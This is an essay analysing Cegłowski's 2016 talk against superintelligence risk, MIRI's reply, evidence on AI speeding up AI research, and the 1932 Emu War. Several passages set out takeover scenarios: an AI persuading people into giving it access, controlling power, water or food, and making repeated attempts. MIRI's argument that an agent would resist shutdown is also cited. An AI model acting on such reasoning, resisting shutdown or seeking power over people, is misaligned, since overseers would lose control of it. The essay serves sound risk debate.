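# Maciej Cegłowski's arguments from "actual AI", "emus" and "Slavic pessimism" against superintelligence risk

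## The 2016 talk and the case it attacks

"Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" is a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski against the fear that an artificial intelligence will redesign itself into a superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and then wipe people out. He gave it on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers, and posted the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He makes a string of short, half-joking arguments against this fear. In the argument "from actual AI", he denies that AI as people actually build it has a way to keep improving itself. In the argument "from emus", he denies that the cleverer side has to win. In the argument "from Slavic pessimism", he doubts that people who cannot build a secure webcam could build a safe superintelligence.

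Cegłowski founded the bookmarking site Pinboard in 2009 and has run it alone since. He is also an essayist and a critic of his own industry. According to his CV, he testified before the US Senate on data privacy.

### The case as Cegłowski states it

The talk opens with a question someone raised before the first atomic test in 1945: might the bomb set the atmosphere on fire? Two nitrogen nuclei pushed together hard enough will fuse and release energy, and if each fusion set off the next, the whole atmosphere would burn. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He then asks whether machine intelligence could also start a reaction that feeds itself.

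The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that it could. Cegłowski breaks Bostrom's case into six premises, and the first four are meant to show that minds much better than ours are possible. First, thinking minds exist, so matter can think. Second, the brain is ordinary matter under ordinary physics, so with enough knowledge one could copy its workings in electronics. (He notes that the physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects quantum effects in the brain, would reject this premise, as would some religious people.) Third, the range of possible minds is large, and nothing puts humans at the top of it. Cegłowski compares this to speed: a cheetah might look like the fastest thing possible until someone builds a motorcycle, which evolution could reach only by first producing people. Fourth, computers can still get smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude,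 whatever happens to the chip industry. He leaves open how far intelligence can go, saying the limit might be twice the human level or sixty thousand times it.

The last two premises are about speed. The first is that a machine mind would operate in microseconds, the time scale of electronics, and could move into a new version of itself without having to be educated again. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvement. As Cegłowski presents it, an AI with any goal, however alien, is "going to want to improve itself".

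Together, the six premises lead to what people in this debate call a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Once the machine is as good as its designers, it no longer needs them and keeps redesigning itself until it hits some natural limit. Cegłowski illustrates this with a robot built to tell jokes, which gets good enough to advise on its own design. The researchers go home for the weekend, the robot keeps recompiling itself, and on Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. Everyone who hears it dies laughing, although the robot has no hostility toward people and is only trying to be funny.

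The six premises lead only to a very intelligent machine, not necessarily a dangerous one. The conclusion relies on two more steps, which he does not number. The first is that the machine gains power by modeling human emotions and persuading people to give it access to factories, made-to-order DNA, or just an internet connection. The second is that it then does harm, because its values have no reason to resemble ours unless somebody tunes them carefully, much as a plant on an alien planet would probably be poisonous. The stock example is the paper clip maximizer, an imaginary AI that runs a paper clip factory and kills everyone for the iron in their blood.

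The proposed solution is what Cegłowski calls a moral fixed point, a set of good values that stays the same however often the AI rewrites itself. This is an extreme version of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. As an example of such values, he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger, who proposed giving the machine humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. "How's that for a design document?" Cegłowski asks. "Now go write the code." He compares the project to the early twentieth-century attempt to put all of mathematics on a strict logical foundation, which he says ended in disaster.

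Cegłowski's summary is fair enough to Bostrom that the other side praised it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the alignment of very capable AI, published a point-by-point reply in January 2017. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* credits him with "a good job of laying out Bostrom's full argument" and makes one important correction, to the sixth premise. Bostrom holds that self-improvement is a useful subgoal for many goals, if it is feasible, not that every intelligence will want to improve itself.

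MIRI illustrates the difference between a desire and a means with the example of staying switched on. An agent will achieve more of almost any goal if it continues to operate, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Getting smarter might be useful in the same way. This correction considerably weakens Cegłowski's separate argument about his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. The roommate is a good counterexample to the claim that all intelligent beings strive to improve, but a much weaker one to the claim that striving would help a system with an ambitious goal. MIRI adds that companies can make money from systems that solve more problems, but not from a perfect World of Warcraft player. The correction doesn't answer the argument from actual AI, because there Cegłowski disputes Bostrom's own proviso,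 "if feasible".

### The inside view, the outside view and the vaccine

Cegłowski divides his objections into those from the inside view and those from the outside view, and he explains the difference with a story. Some people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. You can take the inside view and examine their reasoning, asking how they know and why the UFO is coming. Or you can take the outside view and consider how similar claims, and the people who make them, look and how often they have been right. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so even if you can't refute them, you can tell from everything you know that this is a cult.

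MIRI counts eleven inside and eleven outside arguments in the talk. Actual AI, emus and Slavic pessimism are all inside arguments, so they have to be judged on their merits. In the outside arguments, Cegłowski likens the belief in superintelligence to a religion (it has a god, an apocalypse and a need for money), objects to reasoning that multiplies enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, and says that believers in Silicon Valley have started to behave like the scheming machine they fear.

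An idea Cegłowski borrows from the blogger Scott Alexander, "epistemic learned helplessness", gives the outside view some force. As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by various crackpots and found each one convincing, then found each rebuttal convincing too. Because the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he should not trust his own sense of having heard a good argument. Cegłowski says he is also easily persuaded, and that late-night radio shows about UFOs used to frighten him on the drive home.

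MIRI replies that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost their money. It accepts that an odd-looking idea deserves a lower starting probability, but argues that the robes should hardly count once you have heard the arguments. That seems right for a listener who can tell a good argument from a bad one, but Alexander's trouble was that he couldn't. For someone in his position, the outside view is a sensible defense, though a blunt one, since it would have led him to dismiss the Wright brothers along with the crackpots.

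Much of Cegłowski's talk is meant to make the idea of superintelligence risk seem ridiculous, so not all of it should be taken literally. After the story of the joke-telling robot, he admits that it is a caricature of Bostrom's argument and says he is telling it to "vaccinate" his listeners, not to convince them. At the end he hopes they will leave "a little dumber" and more immune to the seductions of AI. The line that Australia has "never recovered" from its war on the emus, for example, is a joke. But before the first of the inside arguments he also says he is going to "engage the substance", and he makes testable claims, which he seems to mean, about how neural networks improve, how conflicts go and how often software fails.

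Ridicule, used as a vaccine against an idea, protects people from a true idea just as well as from a false one. Medical vaccines don't have this drawback, because nobody wants the disease. MIRI makes a similar but more general point that the arguments worth having are those more likely to work if their conclusion is true than if it is false.

Amid the jokes, Cegłowski says plainly that the pressing questions about machine learning are "about how people can exploit other people", or carelessly build immoral behavior into automated systems. He argues that the AI of 2016 ran on data, that companies were about to put microphones in everyone's home to collect more of it, and that the people in charge of this "very powerful system of social control" had let a crazy idea distract them. He says it is as if the bomb's designers in 1945 had thought only about whether it would ignite the atmosphere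 and forgotten that they were making nuclear weapons.

The concern was not new for him. *Maciej Cegłowski*, a short biography from the scholarly society SASE, mentions that he had compared big stores of data on internet users to the archives of the Communist secret police in his native Eastern Europe. MIRI thinks the fear of distraction is misplaced. It argues that attention to one danger from AI tends to draw attention to related ones, and that the long-term problem looks harder and so needs an earlier start. Neither side offers data on where people's attention goes. Even if Cegłowski is right that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from other dangers, the worry could still be correct.

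### Who has answered, and what Cegłowski has said since

MIRI's reply is the most thorough because it addresses the arguments one at a time. MIRI is also an interested party, since Yudkowsky, whom Cegłowski mocks in the talk, co-founded it. Liron Shapira revisited the arguments on his podcast in August 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the talk drew 580 comments in December 2016 and another 248 in November 2018. thoughtpeddler's thread *Superintelligence* (2026) brought it back on 1 June 2026, and in the same month a short item on the blog Boing Boing, *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, passed its main points on to a wider public. The commenters in the June thread disagree about nearly everything. One, api, calls the extreme takeoff scenario silly and says that it distracts from realistic dangers such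 as mass surveillance, which is very close to Cegłowski's own view. Another, smaudet, returns to the burning atmosphere and makes the good point that hard numbers settled that question, but nobody has such numbers for AI. The thread shows what some readers think, but it isn't evidence about how AI behaves.

Cegłowski has mostly moved on to space. The newest posts on his blog, from February 2025 to March 2026, are about Mars and NASA's Artemis II mission, and *new martian writing* (2026) invites readers to subscribe to a newsletter about Mars exploration. His CV, however, says he is looking for work on the "social and civilizational consequences of AI", with organizations that recognize how transformative the technology is but are uneasy about "the cramped terms of the current debate". The CV is undated, but it lists seventeen years of solo work, which places it around 2026. He also programs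 with AI, and jokes that years of writing Perl, a language with a reputation for being unreadable, prepared him well for "muttering inscrutable incantations at an AI".

This is probably not a change of heart. He called machine intelligence a "world-changing technology" in 2016 too, and his CV still lists the talk (misdated to 2015) among his highlights, as a critique of "hard takeoff scenarios". He does not say there whether he still holds the three arguments.

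### Where the three arguments strike

Cegłowski uses "actual AI" to attack the sixth premise, the step to runaway self-improvement. He uses "emus" to attack one of the steps he left unnumbered, from superior intelligence to power over people. He uses "Slavic pessimism" to attack the proposed solution, the hope that somebody will design values that hold, and not any of the steps leading to disaster. The Hacker News commenter socalgal2 complained that this was "not an argument against superintelligence" at all, which is correct in that it gives no reason to doubt the danger.

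It helps to write the case as a product. For the disaster Cegłowski describes, an AI has to run away from us in ability, that ability has to give it power, and its values have to be bad ones:

P(disaster) = P(runaway) × P(power, given a runaway) × P(bad values, given both)

If the arguments from actual AI and emus are sound, they lower the first and second factors respectively. But if people really can't build anything right, as Slavic pessimism holds, the third factor rises. With an invented figure of one half for each factor, the chance of disaster is one in eight, or 12.5%. If Slavic pessimism makes it almost certain that the values will come out wrong, and the third factor rises to nine tenths, the chance goes up to 22.5%. To bring it back below 12.5%, at least one of the other two arguments has to lower its factor enough to offset the increase. For instance, if the argument from actual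 AI cuts the chance of a runaway to one in ten, the total falls to 4.5%.

So the three arguments are not separate proofs that there is nothing to fear, and a listener who accepted only the last should be more worried. The product also covers only the fast route to superintelligence. An AI that surpassed people over decades, with their help at every stage, would not need the runaway self-improvement that Cegłowski disputes in the argument from actual AI, but it would raise the same questions about power and values.

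## Actual AI: can data-trained networks improve themselves?

In the argument from actual AI, Cegłowski attacks the step in Bostrom's case where the machine begins to redesign itself. The AI that worked in 2016 consisted of neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, from examples. Cegłowski makes three claims about these networks:

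1. AI succeeds when people pour "absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks", not when they write complex algorithms that improve themselves.
2. The breakthroughs depend on the availability of all that data more than on radical new algorithms.
3. A trained network is fairly opaque. It has no part that anyone could adjust again and again to make it better, short of retraining it on more data, so it can't improve itself in the way the superintelligence story requires.

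Cegłowski's later argument from brain surgery supports the claim about opacity. He says he can't point to the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected. He suspects that artificial networks are too interconnected as well, yet a hard takeoff requires some feature of the AI that it can keep optimizing to get better at self-improvement.

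Cegłowski argues that, because of how networks are built, one could pass every test and still have no part it could tweak to improve itself. People often summarize this as a complaint that current AI is brittle, meaning that it breaks on anything unlike its training examples. The talk doesn't make that argument, and Cegłowski's point would still hold if better performance cured the brittleness.

MIRI replies briefly that the argument may be true, but that people can have good reason to think about smarter-than-human AI now without believing it is imminent, because the problem is important and there is useful research to do already. In effect, MIRI treats the argument as bearing on when such AI will arrive, not whether it will. MIRI adds in parentheses, "Also, that may not be true." The reply is fair, since Cegłowski was describing the methods of 2016 and people may invent others, but it leaves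 open whether networks of this kind can improve themselves.

MIRI says more about the brain surgery argument. A person who discovered a better way to build neurons couldn't install them, but an AI that found a more efficient way to do its own arithmetic could patch itself, restart and run faster, or copy its code to make a "child" agent. Such a patch doesn't change the weights, so the network gets faster but stays as opaque as before.

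A stronger reply is that what AI can't do today is evidence only of its present level. To forecast where it will be in ten years, you also need the capability trend, meaning the measured change over time in what AI systems can do, and some idea of where that trend has to stop. But Cegłowski wasn't just listing failures. If a trained network really has no part to adjust, that limits self-improvement, and rising test scores won't remove the limit. To refute him, someone would also have to find a way for such a network to improve itself.

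### Data, practice and algorithms

Cegłowski's claim about data and simple networks has held up well. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, describes modern AI in almost the same terms in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that today's methods mostly harness the intelligence from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a program to predict a very large body of data.

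Researchers call this stage pretraining, and they measure how well it went by the pretraining loss. They show the model text it has never seen and record the probability p that it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Over N pieces,

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A model that predicts better has a lower loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 predict the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast, so pretraining is still improving the models.

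But that account is now incomplete. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining strength barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all the progress came from later training and from the shift to models that reason at length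 before they answer.

Reinforcement learning also needs less human data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol seven months before Cegłowski's talk, had learned from human games and then from games against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from the rules, used no human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Cegłowski's wording would still be accurate if the model's own attempts counted as a new kind of data, but this would do little to support his argument, because the system makes that data itself.

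The claim that data matter more than algorithms has held up less well. Less than eight months after the talk, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training methods have kept improving since. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates of how fast. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves fourfold each year, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about threefold. At the threefold rate, a training run that takes 81 units of computing power today would need only one unit four years from now. Some of that gain probably comes from better-chosen data rather than better algorithms.

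### The surgeon's successor

Trained networks are still opaque, as Pachocki concedes with the phrase "less interpretable". No lab makes its next model by opening up the last one and adjusting the right weights. But Cegłowski allows an exception, "short of retraining on even more data". This exception is very large, because retraining is how labs make better models anyway. A network may be unable to operate on itself, but an AI system can still write the training code, run the experiments and build the practice tasks for the network that replaces it. The surgeon in Cegłowski's argument doesn't need to operate on his own brain if he can help train a better surgeon. This still counts as recursive self-improvement, because the improved system can then help make the next one.

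Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) was an early and modest case of a data-trained network helping to improve itself. Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which sped up the operation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is not runaway self-improvement, and the method works only where a computer can score the result. But AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster without anyone having to understand what is inside Gemini.

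By late 2026 AI systems were doing a much wider range of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming jobs, finish researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from people learning which jobs to hand over.

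Similarly, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check on whether the work has made Anthropic's models improve faster. On well-defined tasks, they were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain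 the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated rate of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the historical rate depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

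People still set research priorities at OpenAI and judge which ideas to pursue, according to the company's earlier report from September 2026, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration*. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI describes interviews in which OpenAI staff credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

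So data-trained networks do have a way to improve AI, and Cegłowski's argument leaves only a doubt about how fast they can do it.

### How fast could the loop run?

A toy model shows what the speed depends on. Its numbers are invented, as an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose each generation of AI does the research for the next one, the first generation takes 12 months, and every later generation takes r times as long as the one before. Then n generations take

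12 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) months

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds 12 / (1 − r), however many generations there are.

| r | First 5 generations | First 10 generations | All generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 months | 54 months | 60 months |
| 0.9 | 49 months | 78 months | 120 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 120 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 73 months | 191 months | no limit |

With r = 0.8, infinitely many generations arrive within 60 months of the start. With r = 1, a new generation arrives every year forever, which is steady progress and not an explosion. With r = 1.1, AI keeps building better AI, but each generation takes longer than the last.

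Nothing real fits infinitely many generations into five years. Suppose that each generation takes at least three months, because training a large network takes time. With r = 0.8, generations then stop getting shorter after the seventh, around month 47, and progress settles at four generations a year. A three-month minimum is plausible, since gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. The joke-telling robot in Cegłowski's story does all its improving over a weekend, which is too short for even one such run. To take off in days, an AI would have to find big gains that need no full retraining, or make retraining much faster. So his remark about retraining is a decent argument against the fastest version of the scenario, but not against one that takes a few years.

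The model also leaves out how much each generation gains. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed twice the first generation's, no matter how many generations follow. We can't determine from the value of r whether such a ceiling exists.

Nobody can yet read r off the trend, because a single measured speedup is consistent with r staying below 1 or returning to 1. METR's figure of 1.9 is roughly a doubling. If help from AI cuts a generation from 12 months to 6 and then levels off, the following generations also take 6 months each and r returns to 1. For r to stay below 1, the help has to keep growing by enough to make up for problems that keep getting harder.

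The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss curve doesn't settle the matter either, because there is a more ordinary explanation for it. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, so the curve would show the company catching up. gw doesn't claim this is true, only that any other explanation has to improve on it, which seems reasonable. Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a fairly small amount of data.

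Two broad indexes of capability don't show the bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they have stayed on trend while the loss departed from it. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output. If the measures differ on whether progress has sped up at all, we can't use them to determine a number like r.

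### Bottlenecks, benchmarks and dinosaurs

Limited computing power is probably the most serious obstacle to a runaway. AI can do more of the thinking, but by itself it doesn't give a lab more chips. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, the project would go only twice as fast even if AI eliminated the other half. OpenAI's September report similarly argues that the tasks AI can't automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power may matter more as other limits disappear.

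Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, uses the same facts for the opposite purpose. AI speeds up only the research work, and researchers find the easiest ideas first, so if overall progress has doubled, AI must have made the research itself far more than twice as fast. That's a good inference about the present, but it also gives a reason for caution about the future, because the next doubling would need a still bigger speedup, on harder ideas, with experiments competing for the same chips. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes the cautious view that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

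Benchmarks can also make AI look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* (2026), a collection of short research updates, includes a March study of code changes that AI agents wrote for a popular programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. OpenAI's figures are less open to this objection because they come from real tasks that its researchers wanted done, but those researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

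AI's abilities also rise unevenly. One sign of this is the gap between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI found another when it compared four measures of capability. Three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, stayed on a straight line. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setup. If so, models improve fastest where they get practice, and a skill that is hard to practice, such as choosing a good research question, could slow progress in the rest. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced.

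In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (autumn 2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a version of Cegłowski's case. He compares people who worry about superintelligence to a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone could clone one. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that lets its believers avoid saying how to build a superintelligent machine. He also says the best coding models struggled to produce programs "more advanced than basic vibe coding demos". Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it.

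The remark about coding models was soon out of date because it treated their ability at the time as a forecast. Within about a year, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Newport's claim that nobody knew how to make AI systems powerful enough to build whole new cutting-edge systems "on their own" is better supported. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show AI doing that, since people still choose the questions and step in on the longer jobs.

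A commenter named Steven, who works on the safety of superintelligence but doesn't think language models will lead to it, wrote Newport a long reply. He argues that brains run on algorithms of some kind, and that if researchers discover those algorithms, running them on large numbers of fast chips would amount to superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement. He thinks this might or might not happen within 20 years. In response to the dinosaur analogy, he says that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning one, and many of them thought it might lead to human extinction, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. His argument is close to MIRI's reply but adds a rough timeframe, and it would hold even if Newport and Cegłowski were right about every network now in use.

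## Emus: does greater intelligence win?

An AI that had improved itself well past human ability would still have to turn its intelligence into power over people. Cegłowski doubts it could, and he gives two examples about cats before the one about emus.

In his first argument, on Idle Words, Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behavior, but even if he devoted his career to feline motivation, he couldn't persuade an unwilling cat to go in. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that the example is unfair because Hawking is disabled. He replies that a new AI wouldn't have a body. It would sit on a server and have to talk to people to get what it wants, and it might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

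In the second argument, the more intelligent party also has a strong body. Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, could try to force a cat into a carrier, but he would be relying on his muscles rather than his mind, and the cat might resist him fairly well.

Hawking and Einstein are each alone, so Cegłowski moves on to an organized group with weapons. In his telling, Australians set out in the 1930s to massacre their emus and sent soldiers in fast pickup trucks with machine guns mounted on the back. The emus avoided pitched battles, melted into the landscape and won. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

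1. The Australian soldiers were far more intelligent than the emus, and they were organized and armed.
2. The emus won anyway.
3. A superintelligence would stand to people roughly as the soldiers stood to the emus.
4. So a superintelligence would not be certain to defeat people.

In this analogy, humanity is in the position of the emus and the AI is the army, so it is an odd source of comfort. A single case refutes the claim that the more intelligent side always wins. But a superintelligence would be dangerous even if it only usually won, so it matters whether the emus' victory in 1932 was typical.

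### Three soldiers and two guns

The real campaign was much smaller than the one in the talk. In late 1932, as many as 20,000 emus moved into the wheat country around Campion, in Western Australia. Many of the farmers there were First World War veterans whom the government had settled on poor land. They remembered what machine guns could do and asked the defence minister, George Pearce, for some.

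Pearce explained his decision to the Senate on 18 November (Historic Hansard, *13th Parliament · 1st Session*, 1932). Farmers had told him that rifles were useless because a flock scattered after one or two birds were shot. He would not give army guns to civilians, so he sent three soldiers with the guns, on condition that the operation cost the federal government nothing.

The three soldiers had 10,000 rounds of ammunition and two Lewis guns, which were light machine guns from the war. On 2 November they found about 50 emus and killed perhaps a dozen. Two days later they ambushed about 1,000 birds near a dam, but the gun jammed after they had shot about 12. The motorized units Cegłowski mentions amounted to one gun that the soldiers tried mounting on a truck. The truck couldn't catch the birds, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire.

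By 8 November the soldiers had used 2,500 rounds to kill between 50 and 200 birds, according to Garner Gore (2016), in *Looking back*. Pearce read in the press that the shooting had achieved little and withdrew the guns. The joke that the emus won dates from that week. The Auckland Star's *Win for Emus* (1932) reports an interjection in parliament that the birds had won every round so far. The farmers and the state's premier protested that the guns had killed hundreds, and that the emus had come back in thousands once the shooting stopped. So the soldiers returned on 13 November and stayed until 10 December. By then the farmers had brought in the wheat, according to MeatEater's *The Great Emu War of 1932*.

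The commander, Major Meredith, reported 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds per bird. That ratio is suspiciously neat, and the total fits badly with his other figures. He claimed about 200 birds for the first week and about 100 a week by early December. Four more weeks at the later rate would bring the total to only about 600. He also claimed that another 2,500 birds had died of their wounds. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* quotes the historian Murray Johnson, who wrote the standard account in 2006, objecting that nobody could have known how many birds were wounded.

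Even 986 birds would be only about 5% of the 20,000. Johnson thinks the guns probably made the crop losses worse, because the emus trampled the ripening wheat as they fled. In 1935, however, a local newspaper, the Coolgardie Miner, credited the guns with saving what was left of the wheat. Cegłowski is still probably right that the soldiers failed, even at the modest job of protecting one harvest.

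### Bounties, fences and islands

People killed far more emus with other methods. The state paid a bounty for each dead bird, and Scientific American's *The Great Emu War* reports that 57,034 were killed in six months of 1934, nearly 60 times Meredith's total. (The year may be 1935, when Press' *Emus Invade Farm Lands* (1935) reported that one district had already paid for more than 4,000 heads.) Western Australians killed another 284,704 between 1945 and 1960.

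Writers disagree about whether the bounty worked. Garner Gore calls it the most effective measure, while Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops* says it had little impact on emu numbers. They seem to be judging it by different standards. The bounty killed a great many birds but plainly didn't get rid of them, since Scientific American puts the population across Australia at 600,000 to more than 700,000. Bounties have generally failed to reduce pest numbers, according to Whitehouse (1976), whose *Bounty systems in vermin control* reviewed attempts going back more than 3,000 years.

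Barrier fences worked better. Pearce told the Senate that emus got past ordinary fences or knocked them down, but Western Australia also had long barrier fences that it had built between 1902 and 1907 to keep out rabbits. *State Barrier Fence*, a page from the state's agriculture department (DPIRD), describes how these became more important for stopping emu migrations. In the winter of 1976, hungry emus moved toward the farms in the greatest migration of recent times, and the fences stopped them at the edge of the wheat country. Sexton (1976), in *Emus on the move*, estimates that about 50,000 birds gathered there, more than twice as many as had troubled Campion in 1932. The State Barrier Fence is now about 1,350 km long.

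Other, smaller emus once lived on King Island, Kangaroo Island and Tasmania, but all of them died out after Europeans arrived. *Ancient DNA Suggests Dwarf and ‘Giant’ Emu Are Conspecific* (Heupink, Huynen and Lambert, 2011) recounts that surveyors described King Island's woods as full of emus in January 1802. Seal hunters settled there soon afterward and trained dogs to catch the birds. One sealer claimed to have killed at least 300, more than Garner Gore's highest estimate for the army's first week. The King Island emu may have been gone from the wild by 1805. The Kangaroo Island emu died out by about 1827, after people hunted it and burned its habitat.

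Wiping out the King Island emus didn't take an army, and there is no sign that anybody intended it. The sealers wanted meat. The island's emus also had nowhere to escape to, whereas the emus at Campion could run off across a continent. In that respect, people on Earth look more like the King Island emus.

### How far the comparison holds

The Australian army made very little effort in 1932. The emus outnumbered the soldiers by more than 6,000 to one, and the soldiers had fired nearly all their ammunition by the time they left. Their defeat doesn't show what Australia could have done if it had cared more about winning. A superintelligence might not care much either, but people usually fear one that pursues its goal with all the resources it can get.

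The soldiers also had a limited aim, which was to protect the wheat, and once the harvest was in they had no more reason to shoot. A machine whose only goal was to get people out of the way of some project might likewise stop well short of killing everyone. But King Island shows that a limited aim isn't much protection, because the outcome also depends on what the stronger side takes and how much of it.

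It is harder to decide whether the gap in intelligence favors Cegłowski. People can do things that emus can't, such as working out what an enemy is up to, warning one another and cutting off the enemy's electricity, which is a reason to expect us to put up a better fight. But we also depend on far more. An emu needs food and water, and Meredith got his best results by waiting near water when drought had made the birds desperate to drink. A city needs electricity, pumped water and daily deliveries of food, and an enemy that controlled any of these could harm the people there without having to chase them.

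The number of encounters probably matters most. MIRI replies to Cegłowski that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emus also adapted, and by the second campaign they had learned to stay just out of range of the guns, but they couldn't invent a way past a fence.

Repetition would favor the attacker even if it never learned anything. If it has a chance p of winning each round, the defender's chance of surviving n rounds is

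P(survival) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the attacker's chance of winning a round, is 5% (an invented figure), the defender survives one round 95% of the time but twenty rounds only 36% of the time. If the attacker learns faster than the defender, p rises and the defender's odds get worse. The formula applies only if the attacker can lose and try again, as people could with emus. Cegłowski could fairly point out that an AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second round, because people could shut it down.

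Even so, the emus survived without gaining control over their future. They were a protected native species until 1922, when Australian officials reclassified them as vermin, and the law now protects them again. People decide which land emus may enter and how many are too many. In July 2026, a Reuters columnist compared the American war with Iran to the Emu War, suggesting that a stronger power does better to contain a scattered and determined enemy than to seek victory. That may be good advice for the stronger power, but the contained enemy has still lost a great deal. Few people would think they had won if they had to live on the terms emus have now.

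### People are easier to persuade than cats

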